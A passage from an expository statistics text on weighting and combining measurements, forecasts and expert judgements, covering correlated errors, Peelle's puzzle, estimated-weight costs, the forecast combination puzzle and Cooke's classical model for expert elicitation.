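The usual calculation goes wrong in this second case because it takes 20% of each reading instead of 20% of the common true value, which makes the shared error look larger for the reading that came out high. *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* (2011) proves that a shared error of the same size in both measurements never produces a negative weight. A negative weight requires a covariance larger than one of the variances, as *Studies of event shape observables with the OPAL detector at LEP* also explains. When the shared error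 is the same size in both measurements, the covariance equals the shared variance, which can't exceed either source's total variance. With a shared error of equal size and independent errors of 0.15 and 0.10, the combined value is 1.15.

The puzzle thus comes mostly from faulty covariances, as Neudecker, Frühwirth and Leeb (2012) also conclude in *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle*. The weighting formula remains the best one when the covariances are right. Yet in slides for a nuclear-data workshop, Grosskopf (2024) remarks that many scientists still see nothing odd in using readings to calculate their own covariance. A larger shared error ought to widen the uncertainty without moving the estimate. But with covariances calculated this way, raising Peelle's 20% to 40% moves the estimate from 0.88 to 0.52, and as the percentage grows the estimate approaches zero whatever the readings were.

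Nisius adds that Peelle's two numbers were a poor test. Even allowing for the shared error, a gap that large has only a 1.5% chance of occurring, so any average of the two is doubtful. The choice of error model matters much less when the data are consistent. For measurements of the top quark's mass at the Tevatron collider, treating the systematic errors as percentages instead of fixed amounts changed the average from 173.21 to 173.26 GeV, a shift far smaller than the average's uncertainty.

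In neutrino research, where shared errors often dominate, researchers now routinely look for this problem. *Improving Neutrino-Nuclei Interaction Models* (2025) describes one precaution: converting the data into a total and each part's share of it before fitting a model, so that a shared calibration factor affects only the total. Similar distortions can remain in the shares.

### How many independent sources a crowd is worth

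Suppose N sources have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation r. Symmetry makes equal weights the best ones. The variance of the average contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², all divided by N²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

N independent sources would give σ²/N, so the correlated sources are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten sources are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. In general the limit is 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts are worth less than two independent ones.

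As more sources are added, the combined variance approaches rσ², so doubling every source's standard deviation doubles the combined standard deviation even with infinitely many sources. This violates Hamburger's sufficiency property, which requires the combined uncertainty to approach a value that doesn't depend on the sources' own uncertainty.

Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Designing Independent Variation*, warns about a second measure of the number of independent sources, calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. When all the correlations equal r, its formula has r² in place of r, so it approaches 1/r² rather than 1/r as the number of sources grows. At a correlation of 0.5, a large crowd would count as four independent opinions, twice the correct number for estimating an average.

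Combining sources with unequal uncertainties and correlations requires the full covariance matrix. *An effective topology-transfer nuisance for Genie-based neutrino-argon semi-inclusive analyses* (2026) uses 64 measured values whose shared errors leave only about 2.5 independent combinations to constrain the model. The analysis also included a check for Peelle's effect, which in its classic form lowers the fitted scales. Here, using the full matrix raised them.

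### Remedies when the shared error is known

In the simplest case, one systematic error, Δ, affects every result equally. The Particle Data Group averages such results using only their independent errors, σ, and then adds Δ² to the variance of the average. For independent errors of 1 and 2 and a shared error of 1, the weights are 80% and 20% and the combined variance is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Treating the total errors as independent would give a variance of 1.43, which is too small.

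The group usually reaches the same result by another route, so that it can average these results with further data as if all were independent. It replaces Δ for each result with

Δᵢ = σᵢ × Δ × √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

In the example, the two replacements are 1.12 and 2.24, and the total variances are 2.25 and 9. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting then gives weights of 80% and 20% and a variance of 1.8, as before. This works only when the shared error is equal for all the results. For other correlations, the group mostly tries to select data that avoid them.

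Correlations also complicate combining sources one at a time. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, take two measurements, 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, with a correlation of 0.875. The two measurements combine to 98 ± 3.16. Adding an independent measurement of 103 ± 3.87 gives 100 ± 2.45, the same as combining all three at once. But combining 103 and 99 first and then adding 101 as if it were independent gives 101.1 ± 2.6. To add more sources correctly, a later reader needs the published combination's covariance with each later source, as well as its value and uncertainty.

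### Remedies when the correlation is uncertain

Negative weights help only if the correlation is accurate. The weights of 1.57 and −0.57 suit a correlation of 0.9. If the true correlation is 0.8, the variance of the combined value is 0.90 instead of 0.54. If it is 0.5, the variance is 1.98, nearly twice that of the fine source alone. These weights improve on the fine source alone only if the true correlation is above about 0.77. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that physicists who accept negative weights must determine the correlation accurately or risk understating the uncertainty.

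Valassi and Chierici point out that once weights are negative, raising the correlation further lowers the combined uncertainty. Physicists who are unsure of a correlation often assume that a systematic error is fully shared because they think this is cautious, but with negative weights it is the opposite. In the first table, the most cautious assumption is a correlation of 0.5, not 1.

Some analysts refuse negative weights and drop any source that would get one. With two sources, this leaves only the more precise one, with a variance of 1. Others use "reduced correlations", which treat two systematic errors as shared only up to the size of the smaller one and the rest of the larger one as independent. The covariance then never exceeds the smaller variance, so no weight is negative. Nisius objects that this forces the combined value to lie between the readings when the true value is probably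 outside them, and that it isn't reliably cautious. In a hypothetical example modelled on the top quark, the full calculation gives 171.88 ± 1.02 and reduced correlations give 172.26 ± 1.02, a different value with the same uncertainty. Nisius would rather have physicists judge the correlation for each kind of error separately and then vary those judgements.

*Averaging Measurements with Hidden Correlations and Asymmetric Errors* suggests keeping the ordinary inverse-variance weights, which still give an unbiased average, and using the covariances only to calculate its uncertainty. This approach is robust, but it can waste information. If two sources have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, weights of 80% and 20% give a variance of 1.38, which is worse than using the more precise source alone.

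If nothing is known about the correlation, engineers can use *covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997 for networks of sensors that may pass on each other's data. For normal distributions, it is the same as the logarithmic pool with powers of ω and 1 − ω. If no source understates its own variance, the stated variance of the combined estimate is never too small, whatever the correlation. For example, with ω = ½ and uncertainties of 1 and 2, the stated variance is 1.6, while the true variance is at most 1.44, which it reaches when the errors are perfectly correlated.

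For a single quantity, the best choice of ω puts all the weight on the more certain source. This rule satisfies ignorance but lacks support, and its estimate jumps when the other source becomes the more certain one. Covariance intersection is more useful for several quantities at once. Suppose one sensor locates a vehicle with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has these variances reversed. With ω = ½, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction, for a total of 3.6, compared with 10 for either sensor alone.

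### What the correlations were worth in a price experiment

Cadahia Delgado studied how a manufacturer can estimate the effect of price on demand from several regions whose errors are correlated because they share promotions, costs and competitors. In a simple case, two of three equally uncertain regions have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent. The best weights are 26%, 26% and 49%, which reduce the variance by 8.7% compared with equal weights. The symmetry property as stated for several sources does not hold here, since equally uncertain sources have unequal influence. Hamburger's formal version covers only two sources, and it holds for any correlation below 1.

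Cadahia Delgado then applied the method to old sales records from Dominick's, an American supermarket chain. In nine product categories, the estimated variance was lower than with equal weights, by 1.8% (beer) to 30.4% (bottled juice), with a median of 9.9%. These gains also reflect differences in the regions' own uncertainties, so they overstate the benefit of accounting for correlations alone. The gain for soft drinks was zero. Eighteen periods of data were too few to estimate the correlations between eight regions, so the statistical method defaulted to assuming none.

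The gains were also measured on the same records used to estimate the correlations. In a separate test on later weeks, one version of the method did 19.4% worse than equal weights on average across ten categories. It did 12.8% better in the six categories where the correlations had stayed fairly stable, though Cadahia Delgado chose the cutoff for stability after the main tests. Using estimated correlations can therefore give worse results than ignoring them.

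Another option is to obtain sources that don't share errors. Cadahia Delgado estimates that five regions with randomised prices could match the precision of about 700 independent regions as uncertain as those in the records. No one has run that experiment, and the estimate assumes that randomising prices would cut each region's error to the level in a simulation. Randomising also wouldn't remove a shock that hits every region at once, such as a national competitor's price cut, and the combined variance can't fall below the variance of that shock.

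### What the ten properties assume

Hamburger mentions independence in only two places. The support property assumes that uncertainty arises partly from the unreliability of "independent individual sources", and virtual sampling treats each source as a sample of independent draws. The other properties are stated without this condition, but the best combination of correlated sources can also violate range, monotonicity, certainty, ignorance and sufficiency.

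The properties are still right for the rules Hamburger had in mind, which receive only a value and an uncertainty from each source. These numbers don't show whether two errors are related. Without knowing that, nobody could justify a combined value below both readings, or a smaller uncertainty after adding an uninformative source. Eick's separate function for clues from the same evidence also depends on knowing whether the errors are related.

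## How accurate must the weights be to beat a simple average?

Cadahia Delgado's estimated weights did worse than the plain average on later weeks of supermarket sales. When sources are independent, wrong uncertainties can also make a weighted average worse than a plain one. The more the sources' true uncertainties differ, the larger the errors can be before this happens. The plain average treats all sources as equally certain, so it is hard to beat when they nearly are.

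### What a wrong weight costs

Take the two temperature sensors again, with true standard deviations of 1 °C and 2 °C and independent errors. If w is the weight on the fine sensor, the variance of the average is

w² + 4(1 − w)² = 0.8 + 5(w − 0.8)²

The loss grows with the square of the distance between the fine sensor's weight and its ideal value, 0.8. Equal weighting is 0.3 away and has a variance of 1.25. Any weight on the fine sensor from 0.5 to 1 does at least as well, so knowing which sensor is better is enough to match or beat a simple average here.

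The table shows what happens if the coarse sensor misstates its uncertainty while the fine sensor correctly states ± 1.

| Coarse sensor states | Weight on the fine sensor | True variance of the result | Variance the rule reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| ± 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| ± 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| ± 2 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ± 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
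| ± 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If a coarse sensor's uncertainty is understated as ±0.5, the weighted average has more than twice the variance of the plain average, and the variance calculated for it is 13 times too small. Overstating a sensor's uncertainty does much less harm, because at worst the sensor gets no weight.

When the sources are more alike, knowing which is better is not enough to beat a plain average. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the ideal weight on the better source is 0.59, and any weight above 0.68 does worse than the plain average. If the stated standard deviations differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.2, inverse-variance weighting gives the better source a weight of 0.69, which is too high. Dropping the worse of two sources beats averaging them only if its standard deviation is more than √3 (about 1.73) times the other's.

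For any number of independent sources, let c* be a source's ideal weight and δ the fraction by which its actual weight is off. Then

fractional rise in variance = c*₁δ₁² + c*₂δ₂² + …

Tukey (1948) found in *Approximate Weights* that errors in the weights raise the variance of the weighted mean by at most about the square of the largest fractional error in any weight, and by about half that on average. Weights that are all within 10% of the ideal raise the variance by at most about 1%, and rounding the weights to two significant figures raises it by at most 0.25%. Since a weight depends on the square of the uncertainty, uncertainties that are all within 10% of the truth raise the variance by at most about 4%.

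Because the loss is quadratic, weights halfway between equal and ideal have only a quarter of the plain average's loss, so they capture three quarters of the possible gain. For the two sensors, the halfway weight of 0.65 gives a variance of 0.91.

### Imperfect weights that still win

Klein and Sprenger (2013), in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, ask when a group that recognises its experts imperfectly does better than one that averages everybody's estimate. They assume at first that members' errors are independent and average zero. They prove that weights beat the plain average under either of two conditions:

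- *Ranking condition:* no source gets less weight than a less certain one, and the ratio between any two weights is no more extreme than the ideal ratio.
- *In-between condition:* each source's weight lies between 1/n, its share in a plain average of n sources, and its ideal weight.

Weights can meet the in-between condition and still rank the sources wrongly. Suppose three sources have standard deviations of 1, 1.2 and 3, which makes the ideal weights 55%, 38% and 6%. Weights of 35%, 38% and 27% give the second-best source the largest weight, but the variance is still 0.99, compared with 1.27 for the plain average.

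Both results have a short proof. Let c be the weights in use and V* the variance under ideal weights. Each source's variance is V*/c*, because the product of ideal weight and variance is the same for every source. Writing each equal weight 1/n as c + (1/n − c) and expanding the squares gives

variance of the plain average = variance with weights c + 2V*S + a sum of squares

S = (c₁/c*₁)(1/n − c₁) + (c₂/c*₂)(1/n − c₂) + …

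It remains to show that S is not negative. The brackets in S sum to zero, and are positive for sources with less than an equal share and negative for sources with more. Under the in-between condition, the ratio c/c* is at least 1 wherever the bracket is positive and at most 1 wherever it is negative. Under the ranking condition, a source with less weight never has a smaller ratio than a source with more. Either way, the multipliers on the positive brackets are at least as large as those on the negative ones, so S cannot be negative. The sum of squares is zero only if the weights are equal.

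The ranking condition covers all weights that never increase with σ and fall no faster than 1/σ², including Cotes's 1/σ and the random-effects weights, 1/(σ² + τ²). If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and unbiased, none of these weights can give a larger variance than the plain average. For example, with uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 1.56 for the plain average, 0.89 for weights of 1/σ and 0.73 for the ideal weights.

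The limit on extreme ratios matters most in large groups. If one expert has a standard deviation of 0.9 and nine others have 1, following the best expert alone gives a variance of 0.81, while the plain average of all ten gives 0.098.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reach a similar conclusion about people who revise their estimates after hearing from each other. Giving accurate members more influence usually helps the group, but giving them too much can move the group's average past the true value, because even the best member's estimate may be less accurate than the average of everyone's estimates. Suppose the true value is 60 and three people guess 50, 57 and 76. Their average, 61, is off by 1, but if everyone adopts the best guess, 57, the group is off by 3.

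The individuals still benefit, as the average squared error of the three guesses falls from 122 before the discussion to 9 afterwards. By the Diversity Prediction Theorem, individuals gain on average whenever the spread of opinions shrinks by more than the group's error grows. Opinions moved closer together in 90% of the 2,236 trials that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed from six earlier papers.

### Bias, shared errors and misjudged colleagues

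Klein and Sprenger then allow for biased sources, whose stated uncertainty measures only how consistent they are. Weights that meet either condition still beat equal weights if the weighted average of the biases is no further from zero than their plain average. This holds when all the biases point the same way and the less biased sources get more weight. (The printed version of this corollary has the inequality reversed, but the proof needs it this way round.) If every source has the same bias, weighting reduces the expected squared error by as much as it would without bias. When both temperature sensors read 1 °C too high, the expected squared errors are 1.8 with ideal weights and 2.25 with equal ones, still a difference of 0.45.

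The plain average can be more accurate if the more consistent source is biased. If only the fine sensor reads too high, equal weighting is better once the bias exceeds about 1.07 °C. Opposite biases are worse for the weighted average. Klein and Sprenger give the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who assess a development's effect on a habitat. Suppose one overestimates by 3 units and the other underestimates by 3, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The plain average cancels the biases and has an expected squared error of 1.25. Inverse-variance weights of 80% and 20% leave a bias of 1.8, which raises the error to 4.04.

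When sources share errors, whether weighting beats a simple average depends on which sources share them. Klein and Sprenger prove that weighting still does better if no covariance is negative and the sources with more weight have no larger covariances with the other sources than those with less weight. It also does better if only a subgroup has shared errors of this kind and the subgroup's average weight is at most 1/n.

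An example with three forecasters shows why these conditions matter. Two have a standard deviation of 1 and the third has 1.5. If all the errors are independent, inverse-variance weights give a variance of 0.41 and equal weights give 0.47. If the two better forecasters rely on the same data and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, inverse-variance weights give 0.71 and equal weights give 0.67. But if one forecaster has a standard deviation of 1 and the two with 1.5 are the correlated pair, inverse-variance weights give 0.75 and equal weights give 1.06.

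The last extension concerns people who know their own accuracy but misjudge everyone else's. Each member of a group of n compares themselves with an imagined typical member whose variance is s², and claims a weight of

s² ÷ (s² + (n − 1)σ²)

The group then rescales the claims so that they add up to one. Klein and Sprenger prove that a smaller s² always gives a better result, so it helps if members overestimate their colleagues' accuracy. The rescaled claims are random-effects weights with τ² equal to s²/(n − 1), so a smaller s² keeps them closer to the inverse-variance weights. For two members with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the combined variance is 0.84 if s is 1, 0.97 if s is 2 and 1.14 if s is 4. The proof requires everyone to use the same s and to judge their own accuracy correctly.

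### Estimating uncertainties from a few readings

Laboratories usually estimate their uncertainties from the scatter of their own readings. Putting these estimates into the inverse-variance formula gives the Graybill–Deal estimator, named after two statisticians who studied it in 1959. According to Kubokawa's *Closer Estimators of a Common Mean in the Sense of Pitman* (1989), they showed that for two sources with normal errors, both need at least 11 readings for the combined value to have a smaller variance than either source's own mean, whatever the true uncertainties. In 1974 Khatri and Shah added the case of 10 readings from one source and at least 19 from the other.

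The number 11 comes from the hardest case, in which one source is much worse than the other and has almost nothing to contribute:

1. Let v₁ be the variance of the good source and α the tiny ideal weight on the bad one. The estimated weight is αF, where F is the random error factor that comes from estimating both variances.
2. Including the bad source changes the combined variance by about −αv₁(2F − F²).
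3. This is an improvement on average only if the average of F² is less than twice the average of F.
4. With n normal readings from each source, F averages (n − 1)/(n − 3), and F² averages (n + 1)(n − 1)/((n − 3)(n − 5)).
5. For n = 11 the two averages are 1.25 and 2.5, which is exactly the break-even point. For n = 10 they are 1.29 and 2.83, so the bad source does harm.

With m readings from the good source and n from the bad one, the same calculation gives the condition (m − 3)(n − 9) ≥ 16. The condition must also hold with m and n exchanged, since nobody knows which source is bad. Samples of 10 and 19 just meet both requirements.

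*Estimating the Common Mean of Several Normal Populations* (Norwood and Hinkelmann, 1977) extended the result to any number of sources. Kubokawa shows that fewer readings are enough to meet a weaker criterion. With at least five from each source, the combined value is closer to the truth than either mean at least half the time. It can still have the larger variance, because its occasional errors are large.

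Estimated weights can beat each source alone and still lose to the plain average. If two sources are equally certain, equal weights are ideal, and weights estimated from n readings of each source raise the variance by exactly a fraction 1/n, which is 20% for five readings. If the true uncertainties of the two means are 1 and 2, weights estimated from five readings each give a variance of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for ideal weights and 1.25 for the plain average. With five readings each, estimated weights and the plain average give the same variance when the true uncertainties differ by a factor of about 1.6. With eleven readings each, that factor is about 1.3.

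Errors in the weights affect the reported uncertainty more than the combined value. A small sample that happens to scatter little gets too much weight and also makes the total precision look too high. Zhang (2006), in *Weighted mean and its uncertainty estimation*, simulated the Graybill–Deal estimator, which national measurement institutes often used to compare their standards. The usual formula understated the estimator's variance by 52–70% with five readings per source and by 18–24% with fifteen.

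Zhang's simplest correction multiplies each source's estimated variance by (n − 1)/(n − 3) before calculating the combined uncertainty. This doubles the reported variance when n is 5 and raises it by 12% when n is 20. The correction matters less if much of each source's uncertainty comes from something other than the scatter of its readings, such as a calibration certificate.

### Weighting by sample size instead

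Ecologists often combine studies with only a few observations each. Doncaster and Spake (2017), in *Correction for bias in meta‐analysis of little‐replicated studies*, calculate that inverse-variance weighting of 20 studies with ten observations each understates the variance of the combined mean by 21% on average. For the standardised difference between two groups, the combined effect is about 10% too small when each study has 3–10 observations. The estimated variance of this measure increases with the estimated effect, so studies that happen to find a larger effect get less weight, as larger particle counts do.

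Their remedy is to average the sample variances across all the studies and divide this average by each study's sample size. In simulations, the adjusted weights made the combined effect more accurate and improved its significance test. Weighting by sample size alone improved accuracy just as much, but it could not sensibly estimate significance, because sample sizes don't show how widely observations scatter.

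Weights based on sample size can be far from ideal when individual observations vary more in some studies than in others. Suppose one laboratory takes four readings with a standard deviation of 1, and another takes sixteen with a standard deviation of 4. The variances of their means are 0.25 and 1. Inverse-variance weights give the first laboratory 80% and a combined variance of 0.20. Sample-size weights give it 20% and a combined variance of 0.65, about twice the plain average's 0.31.

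*Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* recommends weighting by sample size when variances are missing or unreliable. The case for this weakens with large samples. *On combining independent probability samples* notes that weights based on estimated variances approach the ideal weights as samples grow, provided that the variance estimates converge on the true variances.

Kulinskaya, Hoaglin and Bakbergenuly (2021), in *Exploring consequences of simulation design for apparent performance of methods of meta-analysis*, tested inverse-variance weights, constant sample-size weights and two other methods on simulated trials with yes/no outcomes. Whether the sample sizes were fixed or random made no important difference. However, the model that generated the trials affected the estimates of between-study variance, so a method that performs well in one set of simulations may not perform well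 in another.

### Studies that look more precise than they are

A study's stated uncertainty is noisy when its sample is small, but it can also be too low because of how the researcher calculated it. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, give the example of pupils taught by different teachers over several years. Observations of the same pupil, class or school are not independent, and the standard error depends on which of these groupings the researcher allows for. Ignoring them usually makes the result look more precise than it is, so the study gets too much weight.

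If the understatement is unrelated to the size of the estimated effect, the weighted average stays unbiased but becomes less precise, as with the coarse sensor that claimed ± 0.5. The weighted average becomes biased when researchers adjust the standard error to reach statistical significance, which conventionally requires an estimate about twice as large as its standard error. Suppose one study finds 3 ± 1 and another finds 1 ± 1, which is not significant. If the second team chooses a method that gives 1 ± 0.5, the plain average is still 2, but the inverse-variance average falls to 1.4.

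In a more realistic kind of manipulation, a researcher replaces an important control variable with a less relevant one, which can raise the estimate and shrink its standard error together. The most exaggerated results then get extra weight. In simulations by Irsova and colleagues, this pushed the combined effect upwards. With enough manipulation, the plain average was less biased than inverse-variance weighting and several methods designed to correct for the selective publication of significant results. In some cases this happened when selection on standard errors was only about a third as strong as selection on estimates.

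Their remedy, called MAIVE, relies on sample sizes, which are harder to manipulate:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts the studies' squared standard errors from one divided by their sample sizes.
2. Replace each study's reported variance with the line's prediction for its sample size.
3. Use the predicted variances in place of the reported ones. The recommended version puts them into PET-PEESE, a standard correction that estimates what an infinitely precise study would find, and drops inverse-variance weights altogether.

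Irsova and colleagues tested MAIVE on psychology findings that groups of laboratories had later tried to replicate. Where the method's conditions held, its estimate was closer to the replication result than the ordinary PET-PEESE estimate in 75% of cases. They also applied it to published meta-analyses, mostly in economics. In 169 of the 239 where sample size predicted the reported variance very strongly, the MAIVE estimate was closer to zero than the original. That fits with spurious precision having inflated the original estimates, but without replications we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

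MAIVE needs a strong link between sample size and reported variance, and it is imprecise with few studies. It also doesn't help if researchers choose their sample sizes according to the effect they expect. When spurious precision is negligible, it performs about as well as the standard methods. Unlike weighting by sample size alone, it can also account for other features of a study's design that affect precision.

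### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have compared weighting schemes on forecasts for decades and often find that equal weights are hard to beat. This is called the *forecast combination puzzle* because, with the right weights, a weighted average can never do worse than a simple one.

Recent machine-learning methods have not eliminated the advantage of equal weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) tested a neural network that learns to combine two kinds of forecast without first fitting each model and then estimating weights. On a public archive of time series, the network outperformed each kind of forecast alone on almost every dataset and measure. But it did better than an equal-weight average of the two in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the difference was small.

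The standard explanation is that the possible gain is small compared with the cost of estimating weights from limited data. That cost has a simple formula. Suppose an analyst has the errors of K unbiased forecasts over T past periods, and chooses the weights, adding up to one, that would have minimised the squared error over those periods. If the errors are normal and independent from one period to the next, then on average

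expected squared error = (T − 1) ÷ (T − K) × the error with ideal weights

With ten forecasts and ten years of quarterly data, the ratio is 39 ÷ 30, so estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by 30%. With Cadahia Delgado's eight regions and eighteen periods, the ratio would be 17 ÷ 10, a rise of 70%, if the weights were estimated from the data without correction.

Ideal weights often reduce error only modestly, which leaves little room for mistakes in estimating them. Suppose the ten forecasts have independent errors, five with a standard deviation of 1 and five with 1.3. Equal weights give a squared error only 7% above the ideal. The analyst would need about 138 quarters, or more than 34 years, of stable data before the estimated weights did better than equal weights.

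Stock market forecasts face the same difficulty. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) compares equal and error-minimising weights for predictions of how much shares will outperform safe investments. The error-minimising weights can exploit correlations and may be negative, but they may be uncertain when estimated from limited data.

A second explanation is that the plain average often cancels individual biases, which variance-based weights ignore. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025), a paper on financial analysts' forecasts, quotes a 2023 review that gives this reason and also says that a plain average has no weights to estimate. The paper still argues that equal weights may not always be best, since analysts differ in expertise.

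Equal weights can also be optimal. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if all forecasts are equally good on average, the best fixed weights maximize the expected disagreement among the forecasts. If every pair of forecasts also disagrees by the same amount on average, equal weights do this. The paper describes equal performance as a plausible default when it is uncertain which forecasts are better.

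Because the loss is quadratic, mixing equal and estimated weights can work better than using either alone. In the example with ten forecasts and 40 quarters, the best mixture is 81% equal weights and 19% estimated ones. Its squared error is 5.7% above the ideal, compared with 7% for equal weights alone. But finding that mixture requires knowing in advance how much the forecasts differ.

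## Do experts' own statements of uncertainty make good weights?

A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a better instrument before stating its uncertainty, but when an expert says that a quantity lies between 40 and 60, that range has usually not been checked against anything. If the range is too narrow, inverse-variance weighting gives the expert's estimate too much weight, and nobody can tell from the range alone that it is too narrow.

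### How often stated ranges contain the truth

Researchers test how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking questions with known answers. They often ask for a 90% range, one that the person is 90% sure contains the true value. About nine in ten such ranges should contain it, but *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that typically only about five do. If errors are normal, a 90% range that contains the true value half the time is 2.4 times too narrow, so the standard deviation it implies is 2.4 times too small.

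Expertise doesn't remove this overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, the experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth than the novices' ranges, which made them more likely to contain it. But the experts' ranges were also narrower, which had the opposite effect, and the two differences cancelled out. Both groups had wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident than the novices.

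Inverse-variance weighting can still work despite this result. If an expert's errors and ranges are both half the size of a novice's, the two have the same hit rate, and their relative weights are still correct.

Weights based on experts' stated uncertainty are wrong when some experts are more overconfident than others. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 expert 90% ranges for quantities whose true values later became known. Overconfidence differed significantly between experts, studies and questions. Suppose two experts are equally accurate, but one's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and the other's only 50%. The overconfident expert gets 86% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a variance 51% higher than a plain average would.

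Credentials don't identify the better judges either. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that some individuals did better than their group's combined estimate, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones. Analysts can reduce overconfidence by asking people for their lowest and highest plausible values and then how sure they are of that range, instead of asking for a range with a fixed chance of containing the true value.

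### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to give experts the calibration record they lack. He called it the classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, list uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the method, which in its common three-percentile form works like this:

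1. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten quantities from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the true values or will soon learn them.
2. The analyst counts how many true values fall below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. If the percentiles are right, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would get shares at least this far from the expected ones by chance.
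4. The *informativeness* score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over a range that covers the whole panel's answers. It doesn't depend on the true values.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.
6. The analyst combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool with these weights.

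For N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the distance in step 3 is

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

If the percentiles are right, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability.

The table compares two experts who each answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The true values fall into the cautious expert's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and into the bold expert's 2, 3, 2 and 3 times.

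| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 90% range | 40 to 60 | 49 to 51 |
| True values inside the range | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | 1.15 | 3.20 |
| Share of weight, classical model without cut-off | 96% | 4% |
| Share of weight, inverse variance | 1% | 99% |

The bold expert's ranges are a tenth as wide, which multiplies the inverse-variance weight by 100 but the informativeness score by only 2.8. The misses cut the accuracy score by a factor of about 60. With a cut-off of 0.05, the bold expert would get no weight. Cooke designed the scores this way so that narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Within a panel, informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three and accuracy by several orders of magnitude, so informativeness mainly decides between experts who are about equally accurate.

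Other scoring rules do let narrowness compensate for error. In Cooke's example, a quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One expert spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, treating 30% of the outcomes as impossible. Another spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, treating 60% as impossible. A rule that forecasters have applied to COVID-19 predictions gives both experts the same expected score.

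With the cut-off, experts get the best long-run score only by stating what they believe. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution its highest score on the test questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

The classical model can favour an expert whose best guesses are worse, because statistical accuracy does not measure closeness to the truth. If the bold expert's errors are normal and half of them are smaller than 1, their standard deviation is about 1.5. An expert whose ranges of ± 10 contain the truth 90% of the time has errors with a standard deviation of about 6. The model gives nearly all the weight to this second expert, whose errors are about four times as large. Inverse-variance weights based on the stated ranges would be close to ideal here, although the combined uncertainty would be much too small. Hemming and colleagues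 describe a case in which an expert whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions can fail the test of statistical accuracy, because all nine true values count towards the same interval.

Cooke expects inverse-variance weighting, which climate modellers use to average their models, to work well only if the experts who state small variances are also the statistically accurate ones. This is not generally true in his data. Hemming and colleagues found instead that their accurate experts tended to be less informative.

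### Results from 49 panels

The Delft collection contains 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their fields. Only 140 of the experts (26%) pass the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) compared three ways of combining each panel's distributions: a linear pool with performance weights, a linear pool with equal weights, and quantile averaging.

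Quantile averaging takes separate unweighted averages of the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles. It is popular because it needs only these stated numbers, not full distributions. But if one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, it returns 5 to 6, which is outside both experts' ranges. The width of the combined range doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' estimates are.

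| Combination | Panels failing at the 5% level | Panels failing at the 0.1% level | Average accuracy | Average informativeness | Panels with the best combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 40 |
| Equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 4 |

Even perfectly accurate combinations would fail at the 5% level in two or three of the 49 panels by chance. Both linear pools are therefore about as reliable as the test can show, although three quarters of their experts fail individually. A linear pool gets wider when experts disagree, and here the extra width offsets their overconfidence.

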